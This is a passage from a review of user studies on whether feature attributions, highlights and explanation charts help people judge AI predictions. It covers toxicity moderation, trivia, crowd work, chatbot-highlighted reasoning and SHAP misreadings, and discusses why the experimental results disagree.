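The phrases chosen by a researcher did not make people significantly more accurate than LIME's highlights did either. But more participants found them useful for beer reviews, at 53% compared with 38% for LIME's highlights in the same adaptive display. The researcher had chosen phrases that sounded convincing, whether or not the classifier had used them.

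### Toxic comments

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested highlights from a model that was less accurate than people. In August 2018, 480 Mechanical Turk workers, 80 per arm, each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They predicted what share of people would call each comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. The correct answers came from ratings by separate groups of 54 people.

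The researchers picked comments on which the model was right half the time according to older ratings. It was right on only 37.5% of them according to the new ratings, so persuading people to copy it would tend to lower their accuracy.

The model first selected which words to keep and then based its prediction on those words alone. The highlights showed the selected words, so they were more directly tied to the prediction than LIME's approximation was. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted little or nothing.

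| Shown with the comment | Correct | Toxicity rated too low (false negatives) | Toxicity rated too high (false positives) | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Predicted label (AI-only arm) | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

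The published false negative and false positive rates add up to the total share of wrong answers, so they appear to be shares of all comments, not of the toxic and harmless comments separately.

When people did not see the predicted label, highlights did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = 0.294), but they raised the false negative rate by 7.7 percentage points (p = 0.004) and lowered the false positive rate by 4.6 (p = 0.034). When people saw the label, highlights moved both rates in the same directions, but by only about two points each, and neither change was significant. Accuracy was almost identical with and without highlights.

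A likely reason for the extra false negatives is that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. Carton and colleagues also found that highlights tended to make people agree less with the model when it called a comment toxic and more when it called one harmless. People could question a highlighted insult, but they had nothing specific to question when a comment had no highlights. Moderators who followed this pattern would remove fewer harmless comments but leave more abuse online.

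The highlights did save time, removing the 1.7 seconds per comment that showing the label alone had added (p = 0.032). Two simpler displays produced similar accuracy, one showing only the most toxic passage and the other marking words from a fixed list of toxic terms regardless of context.

Carton and colleagues suggest that finding potentially offensive words may be easier than predicting how others will take them. *BiasX* (2023) offers some support, although it tested written explanations and not attributions. In its experiment with over 450 participants, explanations of the prejudice a post implies helped people detect subtly toxic posts.

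Modern attribution methods can still highlight isolated words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to harmless comments that a classifier had flagged as toxic, and found that SHAP sometimes highlighted single swear words or political terms that were not abusive in context. These highlights might help a moderator see why a flag is wrong, but the paper did not test this.

### Quiz players with different kinds of help

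Highlights were more useful in a quiz experiment, particularly for experts. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) studied Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, with harder clues first. Players can interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong answer after an interruption loses five.

The computer compared each question with Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions, and updated its help every four words. It could show three aids:

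- its ten best guesses with their scores
- passages from the sources that best matched the question, called evidence
- highlights on the words in the question that matched this evidence

Each player saw different combinations of help on different questions, including no help. The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions in total, and 30 novices from Mechanical Turk, who answered 600.

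Of the three aids used alone, highlights improved experts' accuracy most, while evidence improved novices' accuracy most. Experts gained more when they saw highlights and evidence together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read before time ran out. Highlights also helped both groups the most in answering earlier.

Buzzing earlier helps only someone who can recognise a good answer. With help, novices buzzed about as early as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. But three experts rejected the computer's correct guess of Copernicus, possibly because the evidence included a confusing "not".

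The ranking of the aids is somewhat uncertain because the analysis of accuracy adjusted for how early players buzzed, so it may leave out mistakes that highlights caused by making people buzz too soon. Experts competed against each other while novices played alone, so expertise may not account for all the differences between the groups. The computer had beaten top trivia players, so this experiment, unlike Bansal and colleagues' experiment, did not match the computer's skill to people's.

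### Good and bad highlights in crowd work

Highlights can save time even if no AI recommends an answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this with workers who sorted research abstracts by topic and decided whether Amazon reviews were about books. In the first experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements. The highlights were passages that other workers had marked as support for their own answers, and two researchers rated these passages as good or bad guides to the right answer. Different groups saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts, while a control group saw no highlights at all.

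Good highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no highlights on any of the three tasks, and bad ones sometimes reduced it. On the book task, workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts were less accurate than every other group, including those whose highlights were all unhelpful. People may learn to ignore highlights that are always bad but be misled by those that are sometimes good.

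A second experiment gave 255 workers a heavier workload. With six abstracts per page, highlights cut the median decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 67%. In this experiment, 83% of the highlights were useful.

Highlights from 2019 software fell well short of that standard. In a third experiment, with 1,035 workers, between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task, and they did not improve accuracy. One program looked for evidence of a topic even in abstracts unrelated to it, so it could highlight a misleading passage. The other two highlighted sentences that summarised the text, regardless of the question. None of the three programs explained a prediction, but a feature attribution can also mislead readers if it marks the strongest evidence for a wrong answer.

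Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tested how correcting highlighted words affects people's trust in a system. Participants could adjust a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic. This changed neither their trust in the system nor how accurate they thought it was. Participants in every group thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. Users who correct highlights may therefore need separate evidence that the system has improved.

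### Highlights written by a chatbot

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting the large language model behind a chatbot to highlight its own answers. The model repeats the user's question with markers around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching markers wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the markers into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

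The model writes these highlights as part of its response. They are not computed attributions, because no procedure measures how much each fact contributed to the answer. The model could highlight a fact that had little effect on its answer or leave out one that mattered.

Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students checked answers to mathematical word problems and reading-comprehension questions. Each student judged ten answers from a pool of 120, half of which were correct, and had up to two minutes for each. One group saw the answers with highlights and the other saw answers without them.

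| | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they failed to notice 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. The evidence for this harm is stronger than for the gain on right answers. A rough calculation, assuming equal groups and using the published spread of students' scores, suggests that chance could easily produce the 5.7-point gain on right answers but would rarely produce the 17.4-point loss on wrong ones.

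Highlights let readers check whether the model copied the facts correctly, but not whether it reasoned correctly from them. Suppose a problem says that Ana had 12 apples and gave away 5, and the model adds the numbers to get 17. The highlights on 12 and 5 match the question, which could reassure a hurried reader even though the model should have subtracted.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve people's accuracy in practice because language models are usually right. Going by the averages, this is true only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would judge about 82% of its answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But accepting every answer without checking it would be right 90% of the time, so the main reason to have people check is to catch the wrong answers, and students were worse at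 that with highlights.

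## How data scientists and lay readers misread attributions

Readers can draw wrong conclusions from an attribution even when its scores are correct, because they misunderstand what the scores measure. Studies published between 2020 and 2026 found this problem among both data scientists and lay people. Showing people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. It worked better to tell them which conclusions a chart could not support and then show them an explanation that answered their question.

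### Data scientists and planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists notice problems in their data. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often run into at work, then built six such problems into a task that used 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000.

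Eleven other data scientists explored the records and a trained model. Five used SHAP charts, and six used a generalised additive model, which makes predictions by adding up a separate curve for each feature, so people can plot and inspect every curve. All eleven had a printed tutorial.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38 for 10% of high earners, so predictions spiked at 38 | 4 of 11 |
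| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers into three categories with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

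The data scientists did well on outdated data, where the question pointed to the problem. For the first four problems, the researchers asked about the affected feature without hinting that anything was wrong with it, and the data scientists noticed the problem only 11 of the 44 times they could have.

The two education columns show how a correct attribution can mislead. The method splits the credit for education between them, so each one looks less important than education is. Someone who drops both because their bars are short would remove a useful feature from the model.

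Every participant had a tool, so this part of the study can't show whether people would have noticed more or fewer problems without one. It does show that a tutorial and experience with machine learning were not enough to make the problems obvious.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools too much because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. This held even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make them nonsensical, although more experienced data scientists were less likely to favour deployment in that case.

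Balayn and colleagues (2022) describe a related mistake among developers who used explanations to look for bugs. They stopped at the first plausible bug, which may leave a more serious one in the model.

### What a Shapley value does not measure

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites a study by Collaris and colleagues (2022), which found that data scientists' expectations of a feature's importance to one prediction did not always match the assumptions behind attribution methods.

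People often mistake a Shapley value for the effect of changing a feature. In the earlier loan example, income's score of 0.20 came from comparing the applicant's actual income with an unknown one, so it does not show how the predicted risk would change if the applicant earned $10,000 more.

For a simpler example, suppose three loan models use only income, and equal numbers of applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. With one feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. The table shows each model's predictions and the Shapley value for an applicant who earns $30,000.

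| | Risk at $20,000 | Risk at $30,000 | Risk at $40,000 | Risk at $50,000 | Average risk | Applicant's score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

For this applicant, income has the same positive score in models A and B, but a raise to $40,000 would halve the predicted risk in model A and increase it in model B. Income has a score of zero in model C, although the raise would have the same effect as in model A. A positive score therefore doesn't show which way to change a feature, and a model may still use a feature whose score is zero.

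Real data can produce bumps like the one in Model B. Kaur and colleagues created one when they changed many high earners' ages to 38. A 38-year-old might get a large positive score for age even though being a year older would lower the prediction.

Another mistake is to treat one person's score as the feature's importance across all cases. In model A, the scores for the four incomes are +0.20, +0.10, −0.10 and −0.20, which average zero even though income is the only feature the model uses. Many tools therefore average the absolute values of the scores, which gives 0.15.

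*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) describes these averages as makeshift because the underlying methods were not designed to give an overall view of a model. An average can hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people. For example, suppose a feature adds about 0.50 to the predicted risk of one applicant in a hundred and has almost no effect on the others. Its average score is only about 0.01, so it would rank near the bottom even though it could decide whether those applicants get a loan. The paper warns that relying on averages may be especially problematic when people use explanations to check whether a model is fair.

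### A mathematical limit on what scores reveal

The problem with models A, B and C is not limited to invented examples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some common attribution methods cannot reliably show how a model would respond to a change in a feature. The theorem covers every method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

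- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The proof also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes some values outside the range the reader is asking about. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further from it. Moderately complex neural networks meet this requirement, but linear models do not.

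Suppose a reader wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk, and answers using only the attribution scores. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer that the reader's method guarantees for every model where the risk rises, and $q$ the chance it guarantees for every model where the risk falls. The theorem states that

$$p+q\le 1.$$

A reader who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right whether the risk rises or falls, which already reaches the limit. A reader who always answers "rises" is right whenever the risk rises but wrong whenever it falls. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination of accuracy in the two cases.

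The proof uses the same trick as the table. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model behaves near the input, then change its behaviour further away to give the feature any score they want. A model whose output rises and one whose output falls can therefore have identical scores.

This result concerns the worst case and might not hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether its score correctly indicated the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, whether for deciding to increase or decrease a feature or for finding features that strongly affected the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

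The image test was more demanding than ordinary use because it treated each pixel as a separate feature. People usually look at whole regions of a heatmap, and the effect of covering a region may be easier to predict than that of changing one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about changes more directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. For the loan applicant, the bank could enter several higher incomes and see what the model predicts. This takes more computation, especially for combinations of features, but it answers the question that people often mistakenly try to answer with a Shapley value.

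*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, and concludes that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

### Conclusions that the chart does not support

Lay people make some of the same mistakes as data scientists. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues (2021), in which people without technical training formed general beliefs about a model from SHAP explanations of individual predictions. Chromik and colleagues link this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do.

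Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine lay people to find out how such mistakes arise. Participants saw a model's score for someone who had applied for a higher credit card limit, then examined three explanations one at a time, including a SHAP chart. They had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if the feature increased, and what the applicant could change to get a higher score.

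All nine participants correctly used the SHAP chart to answer the first two questions. The chart could not answer the other two, but participants rarely recognised this. Four thought a feature's bar showed how the score would change if the feature increased. One of them, considering three features with negative bars, reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Three people also used the directions of the bars to decide what the applicant should change.

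These participants could read the bars, but they had a reasonable question that the chart could not answer, so they relied on their own assumptions about how the chart worked. Other information did not necessarily change their minds. When Xuan and colleagues showed all three explanations together, people often kept using their favourite one for every question, and some took agreement between two charts as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

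A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It gave people the information they wanted but did not explain why their original reading was wrong.

### Teaching people what a chart leaves out

Xuan and colleagues then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot designed to correct these mistakes. When someone asks a question that can't be answered from the current chart, the chatbot explains why, then shows another explanation that can be used to answer it. The researchers tested it in an online experiment with 316 participants, most of whom had limited knowledge of AI.

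Of the participants, 158 saw SHAP charts. One group had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also use a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits but did not show other explanations. The third group used the full chatbot. People in both chatbot groups asked at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

All three groups then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The SHAP charts contained enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

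| Help before the test | Correct when the chart had the answer | Recognised that the chart had no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also showed other explanations | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Explaining the limits helped people recognize unanswerable questions, and adding another explanation significantly improved their recognition again. People in the chatbot groups also did better when the chart contained the answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. Even with the full chatbot, people gave unsupported answers to about a third of the unanswerable questions.

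The other 158 participants saw curves that show how the prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies. Readers can use these curves to answer what-if questions, which they cannot do with SHAP, but the curves do not show how much each feature contributed to the current prediction. Without a chatbot, people recognised only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the full chatbot raised this to 60.6%. Replacing SHAP with another chart can therefore help readers answer one question but also give them something new to misread.

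The chatbot groups also spent more time on the study, about 16 minutes on average versus 10 without a chatbot, so some of their improvement may have come from extra practice. Practice is less likely to explain the full chatbot's advantage over the simpler version, since people spent about the same time with both. The test came straight after the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether they made better decisions with them.

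The evidence for ordinary tutorials is weaker. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine learning practitioners who used a different explanation tool. Most used it successfully but struggled with some of the underlying concepts, and the paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. Kaur and colleagues' participants misunderstood the charts despite having tutorials. Neither study compared people with and without a tutorial, so tutorials may help but not be enough on their own.

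### Word length and neighbouring words

When attribution scores are shown by colouring words, people can misjudge the size of a score even if they know what it means. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how important highlighted words were to a model. The ratings depended partly on irrelevant properties such as word length, even though the colour already showed each word's importance.

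Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections. One adjusted the colours to make up for people's tendency to overrate or underrate certain words, and the other replaced the colours with bar charts. Both reduced some of the distortion.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that highlighting one word can change how important people think a neighbouring word is. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether the two words formed a phrase. This could matter for a phrase such as "not good", which a reader may judge as a unit although the method scored each word separately.

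### Adding up the bars

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use bar charts for forward simulation. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they worked. Some saw signed bars, which show how strongly each feature counts towards one label or the other. Others saw unsigned bars, which show how much each feature supports the prediction but not which label it points to.

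Students who saw signed bars all added them up, at least roughly, and chose the label with more support. Students who saw unsigned bars used several strategies:

- Some guessed which label each feature pointed to and then added up the bars.
- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the feature values. For example, one student chose a label according to whether acidity or alcohol had the longer bar.
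- Some became confused and ignored the bars.

Looking only at the bars is a mistake because the same bar can mean different things. Alcohol might have a long bar for one wine because its alcohol content is high and for another because it is low, and these could support opposite labels.

The main study had 335 participants from Prolific. Another 165 people failed questions about how to read the display, so the results cover only people who understood its basics. Each person used five features to predict a model's labels for income, forest type or wine quality. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then judged new cases with and without the bars, and did all of this twice. A control group never saw the bars.

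| Display | Incomes | Forests | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw bars | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned bars visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Practised with unsigned bars, now hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Practised with signed bars, now hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with visible signed bars than with no bars on all three tasks. But on the forest task, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when the bars disappeared, slightly below that of the group that had never seen them. Participants had learned to read the answer from the chart without learning how the model classified forests.

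Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that practising with either type of bar had a lasting benefit, but their detailed results give only limited support for this. Of the six comparisons between people whose bars were hidden and people who never had any, only the one for unsigned bars on wines was significant. The gain of 11.3 percentage points from signed bars on incomes would be useful if real, but it was not significant.

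Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX, a computer model of human reasoning, to infer which strategy each participant used. When people saw unsigned bars, CoAX matched 37–39% of sessions to adding up the bars, 22–35% to ignoring them, and only 3–7% to looking at the bars alone. People who added up the bars were generally the most accurate. These figures are estimates, since CoAX could match people only to strategies the researchers had programmed, and 14.2% of participants fitted random guessing best.

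Showing the direction of each bar made people's strategies more consistent and their predictions about forests and wines more accurate, so it may prevent some misreadings. This helps people predict the model's output but not judge whether that output is wrong.

The results with hidden bars are the fairest comparison with *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which also tested forward simulation and did not show explanations during the test because the explanations could give away the model's answer. Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on text and tables, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's output for tables but not for text. The income task in the CoAX study also used LIME and suggests a similar benefit, though less conclusively.

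## Why the experiments disagree

The experiments disagree largely because they gave people different tasks. Attributions helped most when they pointed to something people could check themselves, such as a suspected defect on a circuit board. The effort of checking, people's knowledge and the accuracy of the attributions also matter, but none of these explains all the results.

The table shows how results changed when people saw an attribution, in percentage points relative to the comparison arm. In the last column, a minus sign means people did worse when the AI was wrong.

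| Task and source | Participants | Comparison arm | Accuracy | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a network's output, Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 people with technical backgrounds | Examples without maps | +5.6 | About +14 on missed animals, +5 on false detections |
| Dog labels, Nguyen and colleagues | About 160 lay people | Label and confidence | −1.1 with Grad-CAM, −5.0 with extremal perturbation | −2.2 and −9.2 |
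| Respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Model's scores | +1.5 with the standard model | +2.3 with the biased model |
| Melanoma, Chanda and colleagues in 2024 | 116 clinicians | AI's diagnosis, in an earlier phase | +0.9 | −4.9 |
| Circuit boards, Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers | AI's score | +7.7 | +10.5 |
| Lung lesions, Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | AI's score | +4.7 | −6.9 |
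| Income and reoffending, Alufaisan and colleagues | About 300 lay people | AI's prediction | No clear change | No clear change |
| Card fraud, Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Model's score | −1.3 to +1.0 | Not reported |
| Antidepressants, Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Recommendation alone | +0.3 with right advice | −3.6 |
| Fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan | 80 lay people per arm | Predicted label | +10.6 | −8 or worse |
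| Beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues | About 100 lay people per arm | Recommendation and confidence | About −1 | Lower |

Many of the small differences could be due to chance. The factory workers are the only group in the table who judged the cases themselves and clearly caught more of the AI's errors when they saw an attribution.

Whether an attribution helped can depend on the measure. Highlights made people better at judging hotel reviews overall but worse at rejecting wrong labels. *In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes the usual standard for reliance, which is whether the AI turned out to be right, from a second standard, which is whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time chose sensibly even if the AI then errs. By the second standard, people who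 could barely beat chance on hotel reviews were right to defer more.

### Benefits, costs and null effects in 47 studies

Müller's 2024 review covers 68 saliency studies, 47 of which compared maps with a condition without explanations. Of these 47, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% a harmful effect and 70.2% no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. For example, a study would count in all three categories if maps made doctors more accurate on diseased eyes and less accurate on healthy ones but did not change their speed.

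The 55.3% means that 26 studies found at least one benefit and 21 found none. It is not the chance that a map will help, and the percentages don't measure the size of the effects. A study with a large benefit overall and a small cost in one condition counts equally towards benefits and costs. Studies with more conditions also had more chances to find a benefit. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, so chance may account for some of the benefits and costs.

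### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Müller mainly contrasts tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or finding its biases, with tasks about the image, such as naming a bird. Maps helped more often in tasks about the model, mainly when the AI was wrong. One proposed reason is that people expect an AI to find a picture easy if they do, and a map can show them that it may still fail. In tasks about the image, maps helped mainly when the AI was right, because they could then direct people to the right evidence.

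Several results in the table fit this contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants improved almost entirely on photographs that the network got wrong, while radiologists improved on X-rays that the AI got right. But maps did not help people predict when a network would confuse two kinds of fox, and in Shen and Huang's experiments they made people worse at guessing the network's incorrect labels. Müller attributes such exceptions to the type of error. A map can show that a network relied on snow, but not why it confused two animals with similar ears.

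Part of the contrast may come from the tasks. People who predict a network's output tend to assume that the network will be right, so they have the most room to improve on the cases it gets wrong. In a yes/no task about the image, agreeing with the AI more often raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong.

The evidence on images is also limited. Müller cites one study of eye doctors and four in which people learned to tell similar categories apart, but elsewhere in the review she classifies two of those four as tasks about the model. Few studies compared different tasks directly, so the contrast comes mostly from comparing studies that also differed in their images, participants and methods.

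The factory workers do not fit the contrast, since they improved both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Müller had expected maps to help people find things, because older research showed that correctly highlighting a target helps. She could not test this in her review because the relevant studies had not separated the effect of the map from that of the AI's prediction. Senoner and colleagues' experiments, which did separate them, were published ten months after her literature search.

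### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. Deciding whether any route leads to the exit may require searching the whole maze, but if the AI draws its route, a person only has to follow the line. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, although another route may exist.

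Most feature attributions don't let people check whether a prediction is correct. An attribution can look sensible when the prediction is wrong and odd when it is right. A person who distrusts an odd-looking attribution still has to solve the case from scratch. Some outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, also depend on events that are not in the data, so no explanation could fully verify the prediction.

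Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where they could, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when they had no explanations.

This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification and had no independent measure of it. They also set a high standard for success, counting the fake-review highlights as a failure because people remained less accurate than the classifier. Four of the five successes used what they class as written reasons, and the other used routes through a maze.

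Verification explains the factory result well, because workers could compare each highlighted spot with a photograph of a faultless board. It explains the radiologists' result less well, because they improved by raising fewer false alarms. A heatmap cannot prove that nothing is there, so it may have reassured the radiologists without giving them a way to check.

Being able to check the answer is not always enough either. Lay people who did the factory task could make the same comparison as the workers, but they still scored well below the AI.

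Fok and Weld suggest another test that could distinguish explanations that help people check the AI's answer from those that only reassure them. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, they expect that drawing only the route to the AI's choice will not help, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will. A heatmap for one dog breed has the same weakness as the single route, because it doesn't show the evidence for other breeds.

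### The effort of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. If checking the AI's answer takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept it.

Five studies tested this with 731 people recruited through Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working without the AI were right 83.5% of the time. The AI explained its answer by showing its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

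In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a highlighted route. The route made no clear difference to over-reliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, it clearly reduced over-reliance and, in an additional analysis, raised accuracy. The same kind of explanation therefore helped only when the maze was hard to solve alone.

The next two studies changed how easy the explanation was to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance compared with the answer alone, although they described the same route. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version. In the fourth study, 114 people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the fifth, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on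 explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

The effort of checking helps explain several results outside mazes. Factory workers had about ten seconds to search a crowded board, so a heatmap saved them a lot of work. People predicting income could read all the facts in a few seconds, and reading a bar chart may have taken just as long. People made many of their final decisions about student dropout in only a few seconds, which left little time to study an explanation.

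Effort explains the fraud results less well. Analysts took longer with attributions than with the score alone, so they seem to have spent time on the attributions, but their decisions did not clearly improve. Making an answer quicker to check can also backfire. Highlights led students to judge a chatbot's answers faster but miss more errors.

The maze experiments are also only indirect evidence about feature attributions. Each drawn route was a proposed solution to the maze, and every wrong route contained a visible mistake. A SHAP chart shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and it can look normal even when the prediction is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that effort matters when an explanation exposes errors, but they don't show that simpler attribution charts would help people catch errors.

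The mazes offer a choice of four exits, which also makes over-reliance easier to measure than in many other experiments. Someone guessing at random would match a wrong answer from the AI 25% of the time in the mazes, but 50% of the time in a yes/no task. The same percentage of wrong answers accepted can therefore reflect different amounts of over-reliance in different experiments.

### What people already know

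Chen and colleagues argue that people need their own knowledge to recognise the AI's errors. They assume that the model's prediction is already the best it can make from the input, so an explanation computed from the model adds no evidence about the true answer. A person can add evidence by knowing, for instance, where the prostate is in a scan and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated AI to control how much people's intuitions helped. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they could not use their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these results support their theory but do not directly prove it. Intuitions can also be wrong, and an explanation that matches a mistaken one could make a wrong prediction more convincing.

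The idea that people need knowledge of the subject to use attributions fits the husky experiments, since anyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. It also fits Wang and Yin's finding that attributions were more useful for predicting reoffending than for identifying forests.

Hospital clinicians, dermatologists and fraud analysts had relevant knowledge and still gained little from attributions. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who claim only that such knowledge is necessary. An experiment would clearly contradict them if people without relevant knowledge used attributions to recognise the AI's errors. The experiment in which lay people checked circuit boards comes closest, but the reference photograph gave them the knowledge they needed.

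### Inaccurate attributions

Another possibility is that attributions fail because they do not accurately show what the model used. In a 2026 experiment, Baer and colleagues tested this by changing only how well a heatmap matched the part of a chart that determined a simulated AI's output. The charts were artificial, so the 200 participants could not use knowledge of the subject to make up for a bad heatmap. Participants who guessed at random would score 50% on average.

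| Overlap with the true part | Participants | Average accuracy at predicting the AI | Named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The drops from 100% to 70% and from 100% to 55% were significant, and the data rule out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain.

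Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases (80%) correctly, while many others scored near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

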